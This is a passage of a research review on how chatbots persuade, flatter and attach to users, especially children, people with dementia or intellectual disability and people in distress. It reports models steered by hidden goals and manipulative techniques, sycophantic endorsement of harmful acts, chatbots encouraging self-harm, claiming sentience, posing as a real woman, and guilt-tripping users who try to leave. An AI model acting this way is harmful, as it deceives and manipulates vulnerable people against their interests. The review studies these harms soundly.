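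Studies of older children mostly measure trust rather than persuasion. For example, the Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) reported fairly high trust and tended to overestimate how well they understood AI. No published experiment seems to test how far a chatbot can shift a young child's beliefs over weeks of use, or whether feedback would protect a child as it protected the students.

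### Intellectual disability

Many psychologists have believed since the 1980s that people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes when in doubt. *Questioning the answer* describes an argument against this view by the psychologist Mark Rapley and others, that the answers may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on the person replying. Adults with intellectual disabilities may also feel they have to give authority figures the answers they expect, according to *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability*. If so, a chatbot that asks open questions could be much safer for them than one that asks "You'd like that, wouldn't you?"

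Some evidence concerns advice from strangers online. In *Credulity in Internet forums*, students with intellectual disabilities were more willing to recommend a forum's advice, regardless of who wrote it or what evidence it offered. But in *An Exploratory Study of Internet Use and Safety Concerns*, a survey of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, 82% of those who answered for themselves were concerned about knowing whom to trust online.

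Few studies have looked at chatbots themselves. *Bridging the digital divide for persons with intellectual disabilities* studied ChatGPT's usability and accessibility with 15 people with intellectual disabilities and four support staff. It did not test whether ChatGPT could mislead the participants, and nobody appears to have measured AI persuasion in people with intellectual disabilities.

### Dementia and mental distress

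Dementia could weaken the protection that feedback gives. The students learned to distrust a bad adviser because they remembered its mistakes, and someone who forgets each correction may keep trusting the same adviser. This inference is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a trial in which only eight people with early-stage dementia used a GPT-4 companion for about a month. They liked its novelty but wanted more meaningful engagement.

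People with dementia may also be unsure what they are talking to. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaching for older adults, describes users who may think that a doctor is reading their messages, that a robot's emotions are real or that an animal-shaped robot is alive. Fan and colleagues mention a cognitively impaired 76-year-old who died in 2025 after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone. This case shows that the danger is real, but a single death can't be used to estimate how common it is.

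Most of the evidence on people in mental distress comes from clinicians and from reports of delusions among AI users. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a survey of Korean psychiatrists, one respondent described patients who talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. Another had a patient who had rarely confided in anyone but became more open in treatment after using a chatbot. Heavy use may therefore be a symptom of distress, a cause of it or a help with it, and such reports are not enough to tell which.

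### Protection and paternalism

Calling people vulnerable can also harm them. Rogers and colleagues warn that the label encourages others to see whole groups as unable to run their own lives, and then to interfere. In their Australian example, a 2007 inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children considered causes ranging from remote services to a history of dispossession. They argue that the federal government's emergency response treated vulnerable people as incompetent and created new vulnerabilities. They call this kind of vulnerability *pathogenic*. It can also come from abusive relationships, including those with carers.

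For *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (2026), Coffey, Krahn and colleagues asked five popular models for stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. The models consistently portrayed those with disabilities as dependent, childlike and needing supervision, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026). A chatbot that adjusts its replies for a "vulnerable user" may be relying on that stereotype.

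Disability advocates defend the *dignity of risk*, the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks, as everyone else does. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment, 14 of them through interviews with family members or doctors. Limits on what an AI system would do, and supervision by carers, helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. People with more severe impairment were also less able to notice a restriction or object to it, so conflicts were less visible and their silence is not evidence that they agreed.

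The concept of vulnerability can be kept despite these problems. The artist and disability scholar Sunaura Taylor, in *On Vulnerability*, describes vulnerability as a real danger but also as a source of solidarity and resistance. Rogers and colleagues argue that people develop and exercise autonomy only with support from others, so the duty to protect someone includes a duty to help them decide. For example, a chatbot can still discuss money with a man who has a mild intellectual disability. He might choose a friend to look over any large payment, which would give him an independent check and leave the decision with him.

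This answer is weakest for someone with advanced dementia, who may be unable to choose the friend or understand the warning. Someone else then has to decide, and that may be the carer who also controls the device. Someone outside the household should be able to review those decisions, because the carer may be mistaken or may be the one taking advantage of the person.

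## Changing beliefs through conversation

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from experiments in which paid adults chat with a language model for about ten minutes, usually about politics. These experiments leave little doubt that such conversations can change beliefs. They are weaker evidence about what happens to Ines, who talks to Jude every evening about her own life.

### How a persuasion experiment works

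The usual design has four steps:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, for example that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns participants at random to a persuasion group or a control group.
3. The persuasion group chats with a model whose instructions tell it to argue for one side. The control group usually chats with a model about something neutral.
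4. Everyone rates the statement again.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the persuasion group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. Without a control group, researchers could mistake ordinary drift in people's answers for persuasion. The average doesn't show how the change was distributed, however. A ten-point effect could mean that everybody moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move, which would be more worrying.

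### Effects on political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. It tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 survey responses. In the final experiment, leading models of the time shifted opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o with different later training but no other differences differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

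Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American experiment, in which 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and then talked with a chatbot that favoured one of them. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on opponents. e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, says the best models shift views on a specific political issue by roughly 10 points.

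Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe such theories. Language models can therefore make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on who sets the model's goal.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

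### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders who could win cash prizes. Participants discussed British policies for a median of 14 minutes without knowing whether they were chatting with a person or a model.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
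|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Nearly half of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

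In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with a model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Changing what people do may differ from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. Ines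 is already tempted to skip the drama club, so a reply might keep her at home without changing any of her opinions.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate manipulation from honest argument, which the political experiments had not done. They ran nine studies with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

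The researchers then assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Cards:** the person read one-sided information cards and did not talk with a model.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the person talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and orders not to deceive anyone.
- **Explicit steering:** the person talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

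Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also give up bonus money to support a campaign group, back their investment plan or try the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the organisations and products were fictitious.

The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. A belief "flipped" if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale. It "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half the remaining distance to the end. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

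| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Public policy | Committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance | Committed money | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
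| Health | Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health | Committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The cards were one-sided too, so these figures measure what a conversation added beyond reading biased material. Conversation added most in finance, where the odds of a strengthened belief were 4.76 times higher with explicit steering than with cards. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive.

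Both kinds of steering increased petition signing, from 34% with cards to about 40%, but neither detectably increased requests for an adviser. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, fewer participants in India strengthened their beliefs, but more took action.

The study also compared how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) with how much they change people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the share of beliefs that flipped was 49% under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that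 could easily be due to chance.

People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more often when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

How often a model uses manipulative techniques is therefore an unreliable guide to how effectively it changes beliefs. Manipulative instructions did make a difference in the health conversations, where explicit steering raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, and the automated count is uncertain, since the judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57% of hard ones. A developer needs to measure both technique use and belief change, because a model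 that never uses guilt may still change many people's minds.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

**Density of claims.** The best-supported explanation for why models persuade people is that they make many factual claims. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, versus 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.

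The contest with human experts tested this more directly. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also changed the length and pace of the conversation, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the claims. Still, the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did well.

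The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the expert study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

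Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In the petition experiments, the fact-based strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, although it still raised the signing rate by 16 points.

**Personalisation.** Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describe the fear of a "manipulation machine" that finds and exploits each person's weaknesses without human help. Experiments disagree about how much tailoring helps:

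- Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.
- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for tailored messages.
- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly better than a generic message.
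- The levers study found an advantage of 0.43 points, on top of an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

The studies may disagree partly because they defined personalisation differently. In the levers study, the models had at most the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. Knowing someone's age adds little to an argument about rail fares. Jude can draw on months of what Ines has confided, and their conversations are often about Ines herself. The results are good evidence that a few demographic details don't make political messages irresistible, but they can't rule out a larger effect from a companion chatbot's memory.

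**Trust.** Persuasion does not seem to depend on people mistaking the model for a neutral adviser. Lin and colleagues' chatbot persuaded participants who knew that it would try to. Studies have also not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, so a warning may not be enough. But participants in these experiments had no established relationship with the AI, so the results cannot show how much one would add. Jones and colleagues' students trusted a model from the first conversation, which suggests that such a relationship may not take long to form.

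In conversation, a model can answer a person's specific objections. In the levers study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, so the evidence is mixed. A conversation also contains far more text than a short message, and some of its advantage may come from the extra claims.

### How long the effects last

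People's beliefs drift back after the conversation, but often not all the way. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' study remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up. After five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

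Two studies outside politics found that the effects of talking to a chatbot did not fade over two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still present after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, including a control group, found that reflective dialogue with an AI system increased people's willingness to admit that they might be wrong, relative to the controls. This gain was the same size two weeks later. Two weeks is too short to tell whether these changes last longer than political ones.

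Almost all of this evidence concerns one or a few conversations. For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Their data could help show whether effects build up, but fewer than a third of those who registered completed all four sessions, and the study had no comparison group that discussed an unrelated topic. Nobody knows whether the effects would still fade as usual if a chatbot returned to the same theme every evening.

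### From paid volunteers to vulnerable people

The effects may be smaller in ordinary life. Payment keeps people in conversations they might otherwise leave, and the models were instructed to persuade, whereas most chatbots have no instructions to argue for or against a personal choice such as joining a drama club. People also know more about their own lives than about public policy, and in the expert study, the models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

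Several of these protections are weak for Ines. She already knows Jude and doesn't need to be paid to talk for an hour. She also can't look up what her new classmates think of her, as a voter could look up a claim about immigration.

The main mechanism may not carry over either. A model can make 37 checkable claims about transport policy, but it could hardly do the same about whether two girls at school like Ines. A model would probably have to influence her through interpretation, reassurance or attachment, which these experiments barely tested. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain did not predict results in another, even among similar volunteers using the same model. It would be a mistake to apply a 10-point effect on policy views, or some multiple of it, to a lonely teenager's view of herself.

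Ordinary adults often change their minds after one short conversation with a model, and they are bad at noticing when its claims are false. Nothing in the evidence suggests that children, people with dementia or people in distress are better protected, though the size of the effect on them is unknown. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable groups, mental health, companionship and romance as subjects for future work. Experiments can fill only part of that gap because researchers cannot ethically try to talk a distressed person into a harmful belief, so evidence on the most serious cases has to come from conversations that have already happened.

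## Agreement, attachment and the strengthening of harmful beliefs

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the model a goal, but in many of the most alarming real conversations, nobody gave it one. The user arrived with a suspicion, a grievance or a grand theory, and the chatbot agreed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Unlike persuasion, it strengthens a belief the user already holds.

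Sycophancy is harder to notice than an attempt to change someone's mind, because it agrees with what the person already believes. A voter who talks with a chatbot that favours the other candidate knows there is a disagreement. If Ines suspects that the girls at school look down on her, and Jude's replies agree, she has no opposing argument to resist. A survey of her opinions before and after might show little change, since she already held the belief. The change would be in how sure she was and what she did about it.

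Agreeing with someone isn't sycophantic when what they say is true. If a student writes that it hurt when her class laughed at her, a reply agreeing that this was hurtful is both accurate and kind.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would accept a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a broader behavior they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. For example, if a user says they think they did something wrong, the model might reply "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said.

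The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of messages. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set described harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. These rates count only replies that took a clear position, and most replies to the harmful statements did not. The models date from the GPT-4o period, so current ones may behave differently.

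Three experiments then measured the effect on 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

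Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Neither a warm tone nor being told that the advice came from an AI system affected how much the model changed their judgment. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they cannot show how much of the gap between the groups came from endorsement in one and how much from criticism in the other. The evidence for "dependence" is also thin, since it is only people's stated intention to return after one conversation. But the effect on judgment appeared across ages and personalities, so sycophancy's influence is not limited to people who are already unwell.

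### How a suspicion can grow

One flattering reply about an argument with a flatmate may do little harm, but *Technological folie à deux* (2026), by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, explains how the effect could build up over a long exchange. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. An invented conversation between Ines and Jude shows the steps.

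Ines tells a chatbot that two girls from the drama club ate lunch without her, and asks whether she is overthinking it. The chatbot responds to her suspicion but not her doubt: "That sounds so hurtful. You're good at reading people." Ines now has what looks like a second opinion, so she searches her memory and recalls that one of the girls looked at her phone when Ines sat down on Tuesday. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to information that fits an existing belief.

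In her next message, Ines states as fact that the girls are avoiding her. Because that sentence is now in the context, Jude is more likely to reply about avoidance than about coincidence. Jude suggests that some people feel threatened by anyone different, and adds, "I'd never leave you out." Ines now has an explanation for the girls' behaviour and a reason to prefer Jude's company. On Thursday she stays at home, where she won't see anything that could contradict her belief, and tells Jude that the club met without her.

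Dohnány and colleagues simulated this process with a similar opening, about coworkers who went to lunch without inviting the user. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, more paranoia in the user's message predicted more in the chatbot's next reply (coefficient 0.45), and more paranoia in the chatbot's reply predicted more in the user's next message (0.37).

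No human took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that the loop can run between two language models. Finding out whether people respond in the same way would require studying real conversations.

### Chat logs from 19 users

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on such spirals. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. They found participants through a public survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. They kept only logs that showed signs of delusion.

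The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels, for what a message might contain. The codes cover sycophancy, declarations of love or friendship, talk of suicide or violence, delusional content and disclosures about mental health. A Google model then applied them to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 judgments, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent and removed the false positives, including more than a third of the messages flagged as violent.

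| What the messages contained | How often |
|---|---|
| Some form of sycophancy | More than 70% of chatbot messages |
| A claim that the user or their ideas had grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% of user messages |
| Suicidal or self-harming thoughts | 69 user messages |
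| Thoughts of violence towards others | 82 user messages |

The sycophancy figure should be interpreted cautiously because one of the codes covers replies that restate what the user has said, as a good counsellor might. The claims of grand significance are harder to excuse. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

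All 19 people expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. After a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. This is a correlation, and people may also become romantic during conversations they already want to prolong.

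The chatbots often handled crises badly. When users sent suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one passage and a third in others. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

OpenAI, whose models produced most of the conversations, replied that the study covered a small group selected because they had reported harm, and that the results did not reflect typical use or its newest models (Singh, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*). The company is right that the logs cannot show how common spirals are. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show whether flattery was more frequent than in other people's long conversations. But the selection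 doesn't change what the chatbots wrote to these 19 people. The point about newer models is stronger, since 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify used GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in February 2026. Another 12% used GPT-5 and still contained sycophancy and delusions. Some of the same researchers have since published DelusionEval, a test for such behaviour in other models.

### Which side keeps a delusion going

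Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same collection of logs to study who influences whom. Their statistical model includes four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each on its own later messages. In the model, a message that endorses a delusion influences later messages from both sides. This influence fades over time, but if another such message arrives before it is gone, the effects add up.

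For a user's message, the calculation has this form:

log-odds of delusion = baseline + (strength × remaining push from the chatbot) + (strength × remaining push from the user)

The odds are the chance that a message endorses a delusion divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half the push to fade. The last column shows the average accumulated push on each path as a multiplier on the odds.

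| Path | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect nearly disappears after a few turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages matter more over time. They stay in the context window, and the model tends to produce text consistent with them. A chatbot could therefore stop echoing the user and still continue a delusion it had already endorsed. In the conversation with Ines, a single reply that called the girls jealous could shape many later replies, even if Ines never used the word.

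The full model also fitted the logs much better than a version without the path from chatbot to user. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed delusions that would have developed in the same way without them. It does not prove that the chatbots influenced users, because something else could produce the same pattern. For example, if a whole conversation is about a sentient machine, both sides will keep returning to the subject even if neither influences the other. Whether chatbots cause psychosis is even harder to establish and requires evidence from outside the conversations.

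### The 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger set of shorter accounts, which the Human Line Project had gathered through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of the 185 usable reports, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. The median age was 35, and 13 of the people affected were under 18.

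Pairs of clinically experienced raters judged that 102 of the 185 reports described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission or discovery, appeared in 57% of the delusional cases and persecutory ones in 34%. Nearly half involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide.

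Only 5.9% of the reports mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but this does not show that most of these people had been well beforehand. Among reports people wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned some psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of reports written by somebody else. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains much of the gap. The figure of 50 validated delusions may also be too low, because a brief account can leave out what the chatbot wrote.

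In reports that gave a date, the harm most often began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it introduced cross-chat memory the same month. The timing is consistent with these changes having caused harm, but the number of users was also growing and the first news stories were about to appear.

Nobody verified the reports, and the raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present. The studies of the chat logs also recruited through the Human Line Project, whose chief executive co-authored the paper on the 185 reports, so the three studies do not independently confirm one another. Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania* describes evidence from a different source, a search of the health records of more than 54,000 psychiatric patients. The search also found signs that chatbots'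 agreement can consolidate delusions.

### Attachment and the difficulty of leaving

Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot in the 185 reports, at 20%. Sharma and colleagues' much larger study linked emotional attachment to signs of actual harm. Attachment can make a user less willing to question what a chatbot tells them. It also makes them dependent on the company's decisions. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users described something like grief.

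Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their makers gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of conversations from three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the software a signal that the person is about to close the app.

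To test how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular ones. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% received an emotionally manipulative reply. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), some tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie, and some described the companion physically stopping the user from leaving.

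In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies from an app increased users' activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was probably low, since most people write little after a goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

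These participants had no long history with the companion. Someone who feels attached to it might find an appeal to guilt harder to ignore. When Ines types that she has to go to bed, Jude replies, "I'll just wait here by myself, then". She could close the app, but the reply makes her feel responsible for a friend who does not exist, so she may stay for another half hour and feel that she chose to.

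Appeals to guilt are an example of a dark pattern, a design that deceives or manipulates people in ways that may undermine their autonomy or wellbeing. Older examples include pre-ticked boxes on websites and subscriptions that are confusing to cancel. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, sets out to adapt the idea to conversation. The researchers identified 37 patterns after examining systems that included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Character.AI, according to Developments Today's *Researchers argue chatbot manipulation deserves its own design vocabulary*. The patterns draw on features such as memory, human-like cues and emotional responsiveness.

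A list like this helps designers and regulators recognise a practice, but it can't show how often the practice occurs or how much harm it does. Some of the listed features, such as memory, also have good uses.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults, varying whether ChatGPT used text or voice and whether the conversations were personal. Dohnány and colleagues summarise this trial and a related study of ChatGPT users as showing that heavy use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly because of a subset of the most isolated participants.

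Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a small daily minimum, rather than being assigned an amount at random, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The result is therefore not experimental proof that heavy use makes people lonely, though people often cite it as such. It is still useful because it suggests that a company could look for trouble among its heaviest users.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closer to testing attachment itself. They altered a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior, then randomly assigned people to different versions. A moderate setting was the most appealing and produced the most attachment. After a month of conversations, participants still showed signs of wanting to continue, but the researchers found no benefit to their psychological or social health. The random assignment makes this better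 evidence that a design choice can create attachment, but the study does not show that the attachment harmed most participants.

### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI later that year. According to her complaint, he had spent months in intimate conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, had become withdrawn and had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Character.AI has since announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, so no court has decided what part the chatbot played in his death.

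The 76-year-old whose death Fan and colleagues mention was Thongbue Wongbandue. He had suffered a stroke years earlier, and his family had noticed he was becoming confused. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and had given him an address in New York. His wife tried to stop him from going. He fell on his way to catch a train and died of his injuries a few days later.

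The two cases involve different kinds of influence. The complaint about Sewell describes an attachment that grew over months and a chatbot that stayed in character when he needed help. In Wongbandue's case, the chatbot itself supplied the central false belief, so this was deception as well as sycophancy. Unlike many isolated users, he also had someone at home who told him that something was wrong, but this did not stop him.

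### Evidence of benefit

Many people feel better after talking to a chatbot. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues found that AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person did, and more than watching videos. These comparisons make the experiments stronger evidence than users' testimonials. In one study, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The companions seemed to help mainly because people felt heard.

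There is also some evidence of clinical benefit. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so part of the improvement may have come simply from receiving attention. The developers built the chatbot for treatment, so its results don't carry over to a companion app whose maker wants people to keep using it.

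Some users credit chatbots with much more. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% (about 30 people) reported that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened to them otherwise, and the same is true of the 185 reports of harm. Both sets of accounts could be largely accurate, and it would be inconsistent to accept one as proof and dismiss the other.

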